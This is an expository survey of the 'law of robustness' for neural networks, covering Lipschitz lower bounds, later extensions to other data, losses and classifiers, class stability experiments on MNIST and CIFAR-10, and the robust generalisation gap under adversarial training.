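Here and in the next bound, $\varepsilon/\sigma$ counts as a constant. Taken literally, this would suggest spending parameters on depth instead of width, since at 20 layers the bound is 4.5 times weaker than at one. Bubeck and Sellke doubted that the advantage is real. Let $B$ be the product over layers of the largest factor by which each layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector, counting factors below 1 as 1. When the activations have slope at most 1, $L$ cannot exceed $B$. For networks in which $B$ is at most $\bar B$, they showed that

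$$L\ \ge\ \tilde\Omega\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p\log\bar B}}\right),$$

where $D$ no longer appears. Depth could then help only in networks whose $B$ is exponentially larger than their true Lipschitz constant, and they knew of no such example that reaches the weaker bound. They count a weight that a convolutional network reuses at many positions as one parameter.

The law also depends on weight size only through a logarithm. Raising the limit on the weights from 1 to a million adds about 14 to $\log W$. Without a limit, the law can fail. In the most extreme case, a class has a single real parameter, and varying it over an enormous range produces close approximations to every smooth function, so the number of parameters doesn't limit what the class can fit.

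Bubeck and Sellke turned this into a three-layer network. They cut the sphere into $2^d$ cells by the signs of the coordinates, leaving thin gaps at the boundaries. For each of the $2^{2^d}$ ways to label the cells with $\pm1$, some function with $L$ of order at most $d^{3/2}$ takes those values, and a single parameter $a$, ranging up to $2^{2^d}$, selects the function. If $n$ is at most $2^d/100$, then with high probability at least three quarters of the inputs lie alone in their cells, and some value of $a$ fits all their random labels. With $p=1$ and no penalty for large weights, the law would require an $L$ of order $\sqrt{nd}$, which is exponentially large in $d$ when $n$ is near the limit. The formal theorem still holds, because $\log W$ is then about $2^d$ and cancels the growth in $n$.

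This construction uses a peculiar activation function from the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem, which states that any continuous function of many variables can be written using sums and functions of one variable. Bubeck and Sellke could not describe the activation explicitly, and they left open whether ReLU networks have similar counterexamples.

The original two-layer conjecture put no limit on the weights, so the 2021 theorem did not settle it. *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks* (2021) had already given another proof for bounded weights, using Rademacher complexity. The unbounded case stayed open until Shmalo's 2026 preprint, *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, which claims to prove the conjectured bound, up to a logarithmic factor, for ReLU and all other continuous piecewise-linear activations.

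Shmalo's idea is that any function computed by a two-layer ReLU network with a small $L$ can also be written with bounded parameters. A ReLU neuron has a kink along a hyperplane, where its slope changes suddenly. Once neurons that share a hyperplane are merged, each neuron's kink contains a point where no other neuron has a kink. At that point, the network's slope jumps by that neuron's coefficient. Every slope lies between $-L$ and $L$, so the coefficient is at most $2L$ (on a sphere the bound has an extra geometric factor). A net over these bounded parameters then replaces the net over the original weights. The conjecture remains open for smooth activations, which have no kinks, except for very narrow networks and some other special cases. The version without the logarithm is also open.

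### Average slope

The network with one ReLU cap per example shows why the law would fail for the average squared slope over the data distribution, $\mathbb E\|\nabla f(x)\|^2$. A standard estimate bounds the share of the sphere where $x_i\cdot x\ge0.9$ by $\exp(-0.81\,d/2)$. For $d=784$ this is less than $10^{-137}$, so 60,000 such caps together cover less than $10^{-132}$ of the sphere. The function is flat outside the caps, and its squared slope is at most 100 inside them. The network therefore fits every random label with an average squared slope of less than $10^{-130}$.

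That network is large, but smaller ones behave similarly. When one neuron serves a group of $m$ examples, its cap is wider and covers at most about $\exp(-d/(16m))$ of the sphere. For any fixed $m$ this is still exponentially small in $d$, so reducing the number of neurons by a factor of $m$ does not force the average slope up to any fixed level.

A Poincaré inequality bounds the average squared slope, $\mathbb E\|\nabla f\|^2$, from below by a constant times the variance of $f$ over the distribution. This bound doesn't help here, because a function can equal $\pm1$ at all the training points and 0 almost everywhere else, which makes its variance exponentially small too. The proof of the law avoids this problem by considering the values of $f$ at the $n$ training inputs, which are random draws. A function chosen in advance will not fit the data if it is $\pm1$ only on a set that random inputs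 almost never hit. Narrow caps fit the data only because the class can move them to wherever the data fall, and the union bound accounts for that freedom through $p$.

At least one other measure of smoothness avoids a size law, though not all do so as easily. Bubeck and Sellke mention the Barron norm, which for a two-layer network is related to the total size of its weights. By this measure, a network can be as small as possible and as smooth as possible at the same time.

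### The law as a generalisation bound

In the last section of their paper, Bubeck and Sellke restate the result in terms of Rademacher complexity. For a finite class of $N$ functions with values between $-1$ and $1$, the usual bound on the complexity is of order $\sqrt{\log N/n}$. If the functions also have Lipschitz constant at most $L$ and the inputs come from a mixture of $M$ isoperimetric distributions, the complexity is at most of order

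$$\max\left(\sqrt{\frac Mn},\ \ L\sqrt{\frac{c\log N}{nd}}\right).$$

The second term is the usual bound multiplied by $L\sqrt{c/d}$, which is 1/28 for $L=c=1$ and $d=784$. The first term appears because a smooth function can still take a different constant value on each component of the mixture.

A small complexity means that training error and test error are close for every function in the class. The law of robustness follows almost immediately. No function has a clean test error below $\sigma^2$, so one that fits the training set to $\sigma^2-\varepsilon$ has a gap of at least $\varepsilon$ between the two errors. With $\log N$ of order $p$, the complexity bound limits the gap to about $L\sqrt{cp/(nd)}$ when $n$ is large. Combining the two gives

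$$\varepsilon\ \lesssim\ L\sqrt{\frac{cp}{nd}},\qquad\text{hence}\qquad L\ \gtrsim\ \varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{nd}{cp}}.$$

This version holds for any bounded loss that changes at a limited rate with the output, whereas the main proof uses squared error.

It also divides the possible models at an $L$ of about $\sqrt{nd/p}$. Well below that value, every model in the class has a clean training error close to its clean test error, and none has memorised much noise. Above it, memorising becomes possible, and the complexity bound becomes too large to constrain test error. The result concerns the loss on unperturbed inputs, so it bounds the clean gap, $R_0-\hat R_0$.

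### What the law leaves open

The law does not bound robust generalisation error. A model can satisfy it comfortably, with about $nd$ parameters, a small $L$ and a perfect fit, and still do badly under attack on new data. The bump function is an example. Suppose inputs are uniform on a high-dimensional sphere, and a random 5% of labels are $-1$ while the rest are $+1$. The bump function fits all the training labels with $L=2$. An attacker with $\rho=0.1$ can change the output at a training input by 0.2, so the robust training error is only 0.04. But a new input is almost always at least 1 away from every training input, too far for the attacker to move it onto a cone. The output there is 0, so the robust generalisation error is about 1. The constant function 0.9 has a robust generalisation error of 0.19, the lowest possible.

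A large $L$ does not imply a large robust error either, as the one-dimensional examples showed. A small $L$ together with a small clean error would guarantee a small robust error, but this guarantee requires an upper bound on $L$, and the law gives a lower bound.

The law also places no limit on models whose training error does not fall below the noise level, such as the constant function 0.9 or a network stopped before it starts to fit the noise. Bubeck and Sellke believed that some form of the law might hold without label noise. In that case a small, smooth function with perfect accuracy may exist, so they thought a proof would have to account for how training algorithms behave.

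Finally, the law makes size necessary but not sufficient for a smooth fit to noisy data. Shrinking the cones in the bump function to a radius of 0.001 raises $L$ from 2 to 1,000 without changing the number of parameters or the zero training error. How a large model behaves in practice depends on its architecture and training. Peter cites a 2023 result by Bombari and colleagues on random-features models, in which the first layer is random and training adjusts only the output weights. By their measure of sensitivity, which is not the Lipschitz constant, these models remain non-robust however many parameters they have. They also found that certain linearised versions of neural networks become robust once $p$ reaches about $nd$.

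In a small test, Shmalo trained two-layer ReLU networks on 192 random labels in 24 dimensions, with a penalty that favours gentle slopes. Going from 24 to 384 neurons reduced $\sqrt{n/k}$ from 2.8 to 0.7, but the steepest measured slope fell only from 5.5 to 4.8. The slopes followed $\sqrt{n/k}$ much more closely in earlier experiments by Bubeck and colleagues. Shmalo notes that the training did not reach the true minimum, so smoother networks of the same size may exist.

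## Later versions of the law for other data, losses and classifiers

The 2021 law assumes isoperimetric inputs, squared error, bounded parameters and a single number as output. Later papers relax these conditions, but most still measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant $L$. For classifiers, von Berg and colleagues replace $L$ with the average distance from an input to the decision boundary, which is closer to what experimenters measure.

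### Bounded data without isoperimetry

Wu and colleagues, at the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning, assumed only that the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1, with distance measured in any norm. No two points of the ball are more than 2 apart, so a smooth function cannot stray far from its average. Azuma's inequality, which limits how far a sum of bounded steps can drift, turns this into

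$$\mathbb P\big[|f(x)-\mathbb Ef|\ge t\big]\le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{t^2}{8L^2}\right).$$

Isoperimetry would put an extra factor of $d$ in the exponent. The rest of the 2021 argument goes through as before and gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$L\ \ge\ \frac{\varepsilon}{32}\sqrt{\frac{n}{p\log(36WJ/\varepsilon)+\log(2/\delta)}},$$

which is of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{n/p}$ if we ignore the logarithms.

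This bound is weaker than it looks, because any function with values between $-1$ and $1$, smooth or not, satisfies the same kind of inequality with $t^2/2$ in the exponent. Von Berg and colleagues point out that even a sharper distribution-free inequality improves on that only when $L$ is below about 1. Peter credits Wu and colleagues with showing that fitting below the noise level takes on the order of $n\varepsilon^2$ parameters, up to logarithms. Once $p$ is that large, $\varepsilon\sqrt{n/p}$ is at most a constant, so a class with few enough parameters to make this quantity large cannot fit below the noise level.

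Wu and colleagues also present the bound as a proof of the two-layer conjecture for networks with bounded weights. But the conjecture is stated in terms of neurons, and a network with $k$ neurons has about $kd$ parameters, so their bound is $\sqrt{n/(kd)}$, which is smaller than the conjectured $\sqrt{n/k}$ by a factor of $\sqrt d$. They also suggest that about $n$ parameters may be enough for a smooth fit on general data. A weaker lower bound does not show that $n$ parameters are enough, and for isoperimetric data the 2021 law still requires about $nd$.

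### The covering argument

Another theorem in the same paper drops the conditions on the function class as well. For any function that fits below the noise level, however many parameters it has, $L$ is at least of order $\varepsilon n^{1/d}$. Since the theorem doesn't limit the number of parameters, the proof counts smooth functions directly.

For a tolerance $u$, the unit ball in $d$ dimensions can be covered with $N$ small balls of radius $u/(2L)$, where $N$ is at most $(12L/u)^d$. A function with Lipschitz constant $L$ changes by only about $u$ between neighbouring balls. We can therefore describe it to within $u$ by recording its value in one ball and then, moving from neighbour to neighbour, making one binary choice per ball, up or down. This describes at most about $(4L/u)\,2^N$ functions, so the logarithm of the number of functions is of order $(L/u)^d$. In the 2021 proof, the number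 of parameters played the role of this logarithm.

Each binary choice can store about one bit, so memorising a fixed share of $n$ noisy labels takes on the order of $n$ choices at a tolerance of order $\varepsilon$. This requires $(L/\varepsilon)^d\gtrsim n$, or equivalently $L\gtrsim\varepsilon n^{1/d}$.

The formal proof adds up the contributions of all tolerances (a technique called Dudley's integral) and finds that the Rademacher complexity of all functions with Lipschitz constant at most $L$ is at most $AL/n^{1/d}$, where the constant $A$ is slightly above 96. A function that fits $\varepsilon$ below the noise level has a gap of at least $\varepsilon$ between clean test and clean training error, and so

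$$L\ \ge\ \frac{n^{1/d}}{A}\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{8}-\frac12\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{n}}\right).$$

The exponent can also be explained geometrically. If $n$ points fill a $d$-dimensional ball as evenly as possible, neighbours are about $n^{-1/d}$ apart, and a function that must change by 2 between neighbours has a slope of about $2n^{1/d}$. Wu and colleagues show that for well-spread points a function with this slope can reproduce every label, so the rate cannot be improved in general.

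For the 60,000 images of MNIST and $d=784$, $n^{1/d}$ is about 1.01. Raising it to 2 would take $2^{784}$ examples, or about $10^{236}$. But $d$ can be taken as the dimension of the region the data fill, because the proof only has to cover that region. If the images filled a 15-dimensional region, $n^{1/d}$ would be about 2.1. The constants make the guaranteed $L$ much smaller than these values. With $d=15$, $\delta=0.01$ and coin-toss labels fitted exactly, it is about 0.002, and raising it to 1 would take more than $10^{43}$ examples.

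This bound does not depend on the number of parameters, so enlarging the model does not weaken it. Peter compares it with the 2021 law for data to which both apply. Without constants and logarithms, and with isoperimetry constant $c=1$, the two bounds are equal at about 208,000 parameters for $n=60{,}000$ and $d=15$, and at about 46 million for the same $n$ and $d=784$. Above these sizes, $n^{1/d}$ is the larger bound. If $n$ grows faster than exponentially in $d$, $n^{1/d}$ is unbounded, so no function can fit noisy data with a bounded $L$.

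Wu and colleagues call this a "curse of big data" and suggest that shrinking a very large training set may make a model more robust. This makes sense only for a model that memorises noise, and it concerns a lower bound on $L$. Their last theorem shows that too little data can leave clean test error high. For $L=1$ and $d=15$, there is a distribution on which any learning algorithm that returns such smooth functions has an expected clean test error of at least $\sigma^2+0.25$ if it is given fewer than about 537 million examples. Robust generalisation error is never below clean test error, so discarding data can raise it even when $L$ falls.

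### Classification losses

Squared error is unusual for classifiers, and the MNIST experiments that Bubeck and Sellke discussed used cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Das, Batra and Srivastava (2024), in *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness*, extended the law to a family of losses that includes both. A Bregman divergence starts from a convex function $\phi$ and measures how far $\phi$ at the true label lies above the tangent to $\phi$ at the prediction:

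$$D_\phi(y,\hat y)=\phi(y)-\phi(\hat y)-\langle\nabla\phi(\hat y),\,y-\hat y\rangle.$$

Taking $\phi(t)=t^2$ gives squared error, and $\phi(q)=\sum_j q_j\log q_j$, for a list $q$ of class probabilities, gives cross-entropy. The best prediction is the average label $g(x)$ for every loss in this family and essentially no others. "Fitting below the noise level" can therefore still be defined independently of the model, as reaching a training loss at least $\varepsilon$ below the lowest expected loss that any predictor can reach.

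In the proof, an identity replaces the expansion of the square:

$$D_\phi(y,f)=D_\phi(y,g)+D_\phi(g,f)-\langle y-g,\ \nabla\phi(f)-\nabla\phi(g)\rangle.$$

Averaged over a large training set, the term $D_\phi(y,g)$ is close to the lowest possible loss, and $D_\phi(g,f)$ is never negative. A fit below the noise level therefore requires the noise $y-g$ to correlate with $\nabla\phi(f)$. For squared error $\nabla\phi(f)=2f$, which is the correlation in the 2021 proof. From there the argument proceeds as before. For $K$ output coordinates it gives

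$$L\ \gtrsim\ \frac{\varepsilon}{K}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

up to logarithms and constants that depend on $\phi$. With ten classes the guaranteed $L$ is ten times lower than with one output. Cross-entropy needs some care because its gradient is unbounded when a predicted probability approaches zero. Networks with bounded weights and inputs avoid this, since their predicted probabilities stay above some positive value.

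This removes one mismatch between the law and the experiments. The larger one remains, because Das and colleagues study what they call robust interpolation (fitting the training data with a small $L$) and treat robust generalisation error as a separate line of research.

### Two preprints from 2026

Shmalo's proof for two-layer networks with arbitrary weights is a preprint dated 7 July 2026 that names no journal or conference. It covers a narrower range of data than the 2021 law: inputs spread uniformly over a sphere in at least three dimensions, or Gaussian inputs. Because the proof counts functions instead of parameters, its bound for ReLU networks with up to $n$ distinct kinks depends on the number of kinks rather than the number of neurons. A thousand neurons whose kinks lie along the same ten hyperplanes count as ten kinks. In a convolutional layer, which applies the same weights at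 many positions, 30 filters at 500 positions count as up to 15,000 kinks, although they may have only a few hundred weights.

Peter's preprint, which appeared later in 2026 and also lists no venue, extends the law in four ways. All four results use squared error and start from the bound in his version of the original law. That bound is $L_0/\sqrt c$, where $L_0=\frac{\varepsilon}{512}\sqrt{nd/Q}$ and $Q$ is again roughly $p$ times a logarithm.

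| Assumption relaxed | What replaces it | Lower bound on $L$ | Added condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian-type concentration | Exponential tails | $L_0/\sqrt c$ | $n\ge Q/61$ |
| One constant $c$ for every cluster | A constant $c_k$ for each cluster, with weighted average $\bar c$ | $L_0/\sqrt{\bar c}$ | $n\ge\frac17\left(\frac{c_{\max}}{\bar c}-1\right)\log\frac8\delta$ |
| A single output | $K$ outputs | $L_0/\sqrt{cK}$ | none |
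| Independent examples | A stationary Markov chain | $L_0/\sqrt c$ | $n\ge 2709\,Q/(\varepsilon\sqrt\gamma)$ |

The result on clusters is the easiest to apply. Suppose that 99% of the data come from a cluster with $c=1$ and 1% from a much more spread-out cluster with $c=100$. The 2021 law has to use the worst value, 100. Peter's version uses the average, 1.99, so it guarantees an $L$ about seven times larger. This requires the training set to contain the clusters in roughly their true proportions, which here takes about 50 examples if $\delta=0.01$.

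For several outputs, Peter reduces the factor $K$ in Das and colleagues' bound to $\sqrt K$, and removes it when the noise is independent of the input.

The other two results keep the same rates, but his conditions on $Q$ restrict where they apply. With 60,000 examples, the condition for exponential tails allows fewer than a million parameters, so the theorem does not cover models with the roughly $nd=47$ million parameters that the 2021 law requires before a constant $L$ becomes possible. Peter proves that some limit of this kind is unavoidable. In the Markov result, $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how quickly the chain's dependence on its past fades. Even with $\gamma=1$ and $\varepsilon=1$, his unoptimised constants allow at most five parameters for 60,000 examples.

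### Class stability

All of these bounds concern $L$, which a change in the scale of a classifier's scores can raise or lower without affecting any decision. Von Berg and colleagues, at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, measured robustness in the input space instead. Let $f$ be a classifier with values $\pm1$. The boundary distance of an input is the distance to the nearest point that receives the other class, and class stability is its average over the data:

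$$h_f(x)=\inf\{\|x-z\|:f(z)\ne f(x)\},\qquad S(f)=\mathbb E[h_f(x)].$$

In the one-dimensional example, the inputs are spread evenly over $[0,0.3]$ and $[0.7,1]$ and the boundary is at 0.5. Their distances to the boundary range from 0.2 to 0.5, and $S=0.35$. The jump, the ramp and the straight line $x-0.5$ make the same decisions, so all three have $S=0.35$, although their Lipschitz constants are infinite, 10 and 1. Like $L$, class stability does not depend on the labels, so a classifier that is wrong on every input can have a high $S$.

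The main theorem bounds Rademacher complexity. Take a finite class $\mathcal F$ of classifiers, all with class stability at least $S$, and suppose that the inputs are isoperimetric and that $\log|\mathcal F|\ge n$. Then, for some absolute constant $C$,

$$\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal F)\ \le\ C\max\left\{\frac1{\sqrt n},\ \ \frac1S\sqrt{\frac{c\log|\mathcal F|}{nd}},\ \ 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{dS^2}{8c}\right)\right\}.$$

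The middle term is the 2021 complexity bound with $1/S$ in place of $L$. Even a large class of very stable classifiers cannot match random signs well.

Isoperimetry applies only to functions with a finite $L$, but a classifier jumps between $-1$ and $+1$. Von Berg and colleagues therefore work with the signed distance to the boundary, which is positive where $f=+1$ and negative where $f=-1$, so $f$ is its sign. Moving an input by some distance changes its signed distance by at most that much, so the signed distance has Lipschitz constant 1. They then replace the sign function's jump with a ramp that rises from $-1$ to $+1$ between $-S/2$ and $S/2$. The resulting function has Lipschitz constant $2/S$, and the 2021 argument applies to it.

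The ramp version differs from the classifier only at inputs closer than $S/2$ to the boundary. Such inputs are rare because $h_f$ also has Lipschitz constant 1, so by isoperimetry it is usually close to its average. This gives the exponential term. The argument needs a connected input space and a mild condition on the boundary. Without them, von Berg and colleagues prove a weaker bound whose middle term is of order $\log|\mathcal F|/(Sn\sqrt d)$.

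### Why a stable fit takes about nd parameters

The law of robustness for classifiers follows in the same way as before. Let $R^*$ be the lowest clean test error, counted in mistakes, of any classifier in the class. One whose clean training error is at most $R^*-\varepsilon$ has a gap of at least $\varepsilon$ between test and training, which a class of very stable classifiers does not allow. With $p=\log|\mathcal F|\ge n$, a large enough sample and high probability,

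$$S(f)\ <\ \max\left\{\frac{3C}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{cp}{nd}},\ \ \sqrt{\frac{8c}{d}\log\frac{6C}{\varepsilon}}\right\}.$$

As in the 2021 proof, $p$ stands for model size. For 60,000 examples with $d=784$, and ignoring constants, the limit on $S$ is 0.036 at one parameter per example, 0.11 at ten and 0.36 at a hundred. It reaches 1 at $p=nd$, about 47 million parameters. $R^*$ has an advantage over the noise level $\sigma^2$ because it can be positive even with clean labels, if the class contains no perfect classifier.

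But isoperimetry alone limits $S$, however far the number of parameters exceeds $nd$. Suppose a classifier assigns each class to half of the inputs. The signed distance to the boundary is then positive for half of the inputs and negative for the rest. Because this distance concentrates around its average, the average must be close to zero, so most inputs are close to the boundary. For $d=784$ and $c=1$, this argument limits $S$ to at most about 0.15.

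$S$ can be near 1 if one class is very rare among new inputs, or if the data form separate clusters. In the earlier example of the sphere with a random 5% of labels equal to $-1$, a classifier can replace the bumps with a tiny region of class $-1$ around each training example with this label. This classifier makes no training mistakes, and almost every new input is about 1 or more away from all of these regions. Storing the position of each region again takes $d$ numbers. Von Berg and colleagues state that their framework extends to mixtures of isoperimetric distributions, but their theorems assume a single one.

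### Scores and infinite classes

The finite net used in the 2021 proof is hard to apply to classifiers with continuous parameters. Von Berg and colleagues give the example $g_w(x)=w\tanh(x)$, whose sign determines the decision. Changing $w$ from 0.001 to $-0.001$ barely alters the scores but reverses every decision except at 0. Each classifier has only one boundary point, so high class stability does not prevent the reversal.

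They therefore require the scores to stay away from zero on average. For a score function $g$ with Lipschitz constant $L(g)$, the normalized co-stability is

$$\bar S^*(g)=\frac{\mathbb E|g(x)|}{L(g)}.$$

Normalized co-stability is the average of the earlier ratio of score to Lipschitz constant. Rescaling does not change this ratio. Because the ratio never exceeds the true distance to the boundary, normalized co-stability is never larger than class stability.

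The proof combines a net over the parameters with a ramp whose width depends on the average score. It gives the same result as for finite classes, with $\bar S^*$ in place of $S$ and a logarithm that depends on the size of the parameters. A network that fits below $R^*$ has normalized co-stability of at most order $\sqrt{p/(nd)}$, so high co-stability again requires about $nd$ parameters.

However, this measure depends on the scores again. In the one-dimensional example, the line $x-0.5$ has an average score size of 0.35 and $L=1$, so its normalized co-stability is 0.35, equal to its class stability. The normalized co-stability is $1/10=0.1$ for the ramp and 0 for the jump, although all three make identical decisions. A low value can therefore mean either that the boundary is close to the data or that the scores climb steeply somewhere without affecting any decision. The law for infinite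 classes does not distinguish these cases, and it does not rule out a small network with a high $S$ and a low $\bar S^*$.

### Experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Von Berg and colleagues trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers and widths from 128 to 2,048 neurons on both image sets, and convolutional networks with widths from 128 to 1,024 on CIFAR-10. They also trained MNIST networks whose neurons apply a step function, so that even the scores were discontinuous. They trained until training accuracy reached at least 99%. They left out one CIFAR-10 configuration, with eight layers and width 128, because it did not reach this accuracy in 400 epochs (passes through the data).

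Computing $S$ exactly is intractable for large networks, so they estimated it by attacking the test images. For each image they ran several attacks at Euclidean distances of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 2 and recorded the smallest change that altered the decision. If every attack failed, they recorded a distance of 2. Over 90% of attacks succeeded, and most failures occurred on the largest networks. They call the estimates conservative because of the cap at 2. But a successful attack shows only that the boundary is no farther away than the altered image, so the estimates can also be too high.

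On CIFAR-10, class stability and normalized co-stability rose with width and then levelled off, as did clean test accuracy, which stayed around 50%. Weight norms followed test accuracy much less closely. The convolutional and step-function networks also became more stable as they grew, which suggests that the result for infinite classes may not need smooth scores.

The eight-layer networks on MNIST were an exception, because stability at first fell with width. The narrow networks took up to seven epochs to reach 99% accuracy and the widest took only two, and longer training moves the boundary farther from the data even after the decisions are correct. When all widths trained for seven epochs, stability rose with width throughout. In the original set-up, it also eventually rose when the range of widths was extended to 16,384. So stability depends on training time as well as size, and differences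 in training time can reverse a comparison between sizes.

These trends agree with the law in direction, but they don't test it closely. The law gives an upper limit on $S$ that rises with $p$, but trained networks need not follow that limit upwards. The widest eight-layer network in the CIFAR-10 experiments has roughly 36 million parameters, while $nd\approx154$ million for 50,000 images with 3,072 input values each. The limit is still rising at that size, so it cannot explain why stability levels off. Von Berg and colleagues suggest that the networks approach the stability of the best classifier available to them, which is hard to check at 50% accuracy. The cap at 2 may also contribute a little to the levelling off. On MNIST, the law's premise may not hold either, because good classifiers make so few mistakes that $R^*$ may be close to zero.

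In a separate test, they used Gaussian inputs in 784 dimensions and varied the spread. When the inputs were concentrated enough for the isoperimetry constant to be moderate, stability rose with width and levelled off, as it had on the real images. When the inputs were more widely spread, stability varied irregularly with width and fell for the widest networks. They take this to suggest that the benefit of size depends on isoperimetry, but say they would need to test more widths and more complex data to confirm it.

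### Average distance and robust error

Class stability is tied to clean test error because the complexity bound on the gap between clean test and clean training error falls as $S$ rises. A 2019 comparison of more than forty complexity measures by Jiang and colleagues, cited by von Berg and colleagues, independently supports such a link. It found that distance to the decision boundary was one of the few measures consistently associated with good generalisation. The bound becomes uninformative when $p$ is much larger than $S^2nd/c$, so it does not explain why the very largest networks generalise.

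The connection with robust generalisation error is looser. When we count mistakes, an input fails under attack if its class is already wrong or if the boundary is within reach. Writing $R_0$ and $R_\rho$ for the clean and robust proportions of mistakes on new data, we have

$$\mathbb P[h_f(x)<\rho]\ \le\ R_\rho(f)\ \le\ R_0(f)+\mathbb P[h_f(x)\le\rho].$$

Robust error at radius $\rho$ therefore depends on how many inputs lie within $\rho$ of the boundary, while $S$ is the average distance. Very different distributions of distance can have the same $S$. For example, if half the inputs are 0.05 from the boundary and half are 1 away, $S$ is 0.525, and an attacker with $\rho=0.1$ can change half of all decisions. If every input is 0.525 away, $S$ is still 0.525, but the same attacker can't change any decisions.

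For a single isoperimetric distribution this cannot happen to the same extent, because the boundary distance stays close to its average. The step that produced the exponential term in the complexity bound then gives, for any $\rho\le S/2$,

$$R_\rho(f)\ \le\ R_0(f)+2\exp\!\left(-\frac{dS^2}{8c}\right).$$

With $d=784$, $c=1$ and $S=0.3$, the last term is about 0.0003, so an attacker with $\rho=0.15$ adds almost nothing to the clean error. But a classifier that splits such data evenly has an $S$ of at most about 0.15. At $S=0.15$ the term is about 0.22, and the result covers only attacks up to $\rho=0.075$.

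Image sets with several classes are more like mixtures, so the inequality applies only within each cluster, using that cluster's own average distance. One class can lie close to the boundary while the others are far from it, and the overall $S$ does not show this difference. The experiments report average distances, not the share of images within a fixed radius of the boundary, so they do not establish how often this occurs. In slides on an earlier version of the work, von Berg and colleagues say that one remaining task is to relate class stability to robust generalisation error.

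## Why robust training error understates robust error on new data

A network can resist almost every attack on its training images and still fail on about half of new ones. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, describe a ResNet, a common type of image network, with a robust accuracy of about 96% on the CIFAR-10 training set and 47% on test images, which is a robust generalisation gap of 49 percentage points. The network was trained adversarially, meaning that at each step an attack alters the training images and the weights then change to lower the loss on the altered images. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a random point within the perturbation radius, takes small steps that raise the loss, and moves back to the nearest allowed point whenever a step goes outside the radius. PGD does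 not always find the worst perturbation, so both accuracies may be somewhat too high.

The problem was still unsolved in 2025. Tian (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models*, illustrates it with a CIFAR-10 network from 2020 whose robust error was nearly zero on the training set and 51.4% on the test set. When a network is trained in the ordinary way to nearly zero clean error, its clean test error is about 4%. According to Tian, the remedies proposed since then lower robust test error by only a few percentage points.

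### How an attack changes the loss class

Yin and colleagues worked out how much the maximum over perturbations adds to the Rademacher complexity of linear classifiers. Such a classifier uses the sign of $w\cdot x$, and an attacker who can change each coordinate by up to $\rho$ does most damage by moving every coordinate the full distance against the label:

$$\min_{\tilde x}\ y\,w\cdot\tilde x\;=\;y\,w\cdot x-\rho\|w\|_1,\qquad \|w\|_1=\sum_j|w_j|.$$

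The new term depends on the weights but not on the example. When we measure how well the class can fit random signs, this term is multiplied by the average of the signs, which is typically about $1/\sqrt n$ in size. The attack therefore increases this measure by at most $\rho/\sqrt n$ times the largest $\|w\|_1$ in the class.

How large $\|w\|_1$ can be depends on how the class limits its weights. Suppose that $(\sum_j|w_j|^r)^{1/r}\le\Lambda$, and let $1/q=1-1/r$. Then $\|w\|_1$ can reach $\Lambda d^{1/q}$. Write $\mathcal F$ for the class without an attacker and $\mathcal F_\rho$ for the class of worst-case scores. For some universal constant $\kappa$ between 0 and 1, Yin and colleagues proved that

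$$\max\Big\{\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal F),\ \kappa\rho\Lambda\frac{d^{1/q}}{\sqrt n}\Big\}\ \le\ \mathfrak R_n(\mathcal F_\rho)\ \le\ \mathfrak R_n(\mathcal F)+\rho\Lambda\frac{d^{1/q}}{\sqrt n}.$$

The attack never lowers the complexity. The term it adds grows like $\sqrt d$ if the class limits the Euclidean length of the weights ($r=2$), and like $d$ if the class limits only the largest absolute weight. Limiting the sum of absolute weights ($r=1$) removes the dependence on $d$, and in experiments a penalty on that sum reduced the generalisation error under attack.

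The factor $\sqrt d$ has little effect here, because $\rho\sqrt d$ is the Euclidean length of the per-pixel attack, which is small compared with the length of an image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing each by 8/255 moves it a distance of 1.74. An image with every value at 0.5 has length 27.7. For linear classifiers whose weights have Euclidean length at most $\Lambda$, the clean complexity is at most $\Lambda$ times the length of the inputs, divided by $\sqrt n$. The attack raises this bound by about 6%, far too little to explain a gap of 49 points.

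However, the comparison keeps the weight size fixed, and a robust fit may need larger weights. In the one-dimensional example with classes on $[0,0.3]$ and $[0.7,1]$, the line $x-0.5$ gives every clean input a score at least 0.2 from zero on the correct side. An attacker with $\rho=0.1$ reduces this margin to 0.1, so restoring it requires doubling the slope, which also doubles the complexity. With $\rho=0.19$, the slope must be 20 times its original value.

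### Complexity bounds for deep networks

Yin and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in which the product of the layers' stretch factors is bounded, the robust complexity is at least of order $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the input dimension. Bartlett and colleagues' upper bound on the clean complexity depends only logarithmically on $d$, apart from its dependence on the norm of the inputs.

An equally good upper bound for the robust loss took longer to find. Bartlett and colleagues' proof works through the network layer by layer. For each layer it finds a finite set of weight matrices such that, whatever the true matrix, some member gives nearly the same outputs on the training data. The argument does not carry over directly to the robust loss, because the attacker chooses the inputs after seeing all the weights. Before an equally good bound was found, proofs either replaced the robust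 loss with a simpler one or accepted an extra factor of at least $\sqrt d$ or the square root of the network's width.

Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap*, avoided both compromises. They required the finite set of matrices to work for every input within the attacker's reach at once, so that the attacker's choice no longer matters. They also needed a way to compare the worst-case losses of two networks. Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be the two networks' losses on one example, and let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the perturbed inputs that maximise them. If $h_1(x_1)\ge h_2(x_2)$, then

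$$0\ \le\ h_1(x_1)-h_2(x_2)\ \le\ h_1(x_1)-h_2(x_1),$$

because $x_2$ is at least as damaging to the second network as $x_1$. Two networks whose ordinary losses are close at every reachable input therefore have close worst-case losses as well.

For ReLU networks, and a loss between 0 and 1 with slope at most 1, their bound on the robust generalisation gap is

$$\tilde O\left(\frac{B_\rho\prod_i s_i}{\sqrt n}\Big(\sum_i\big(a_i/s_i\big)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}}\right).$$

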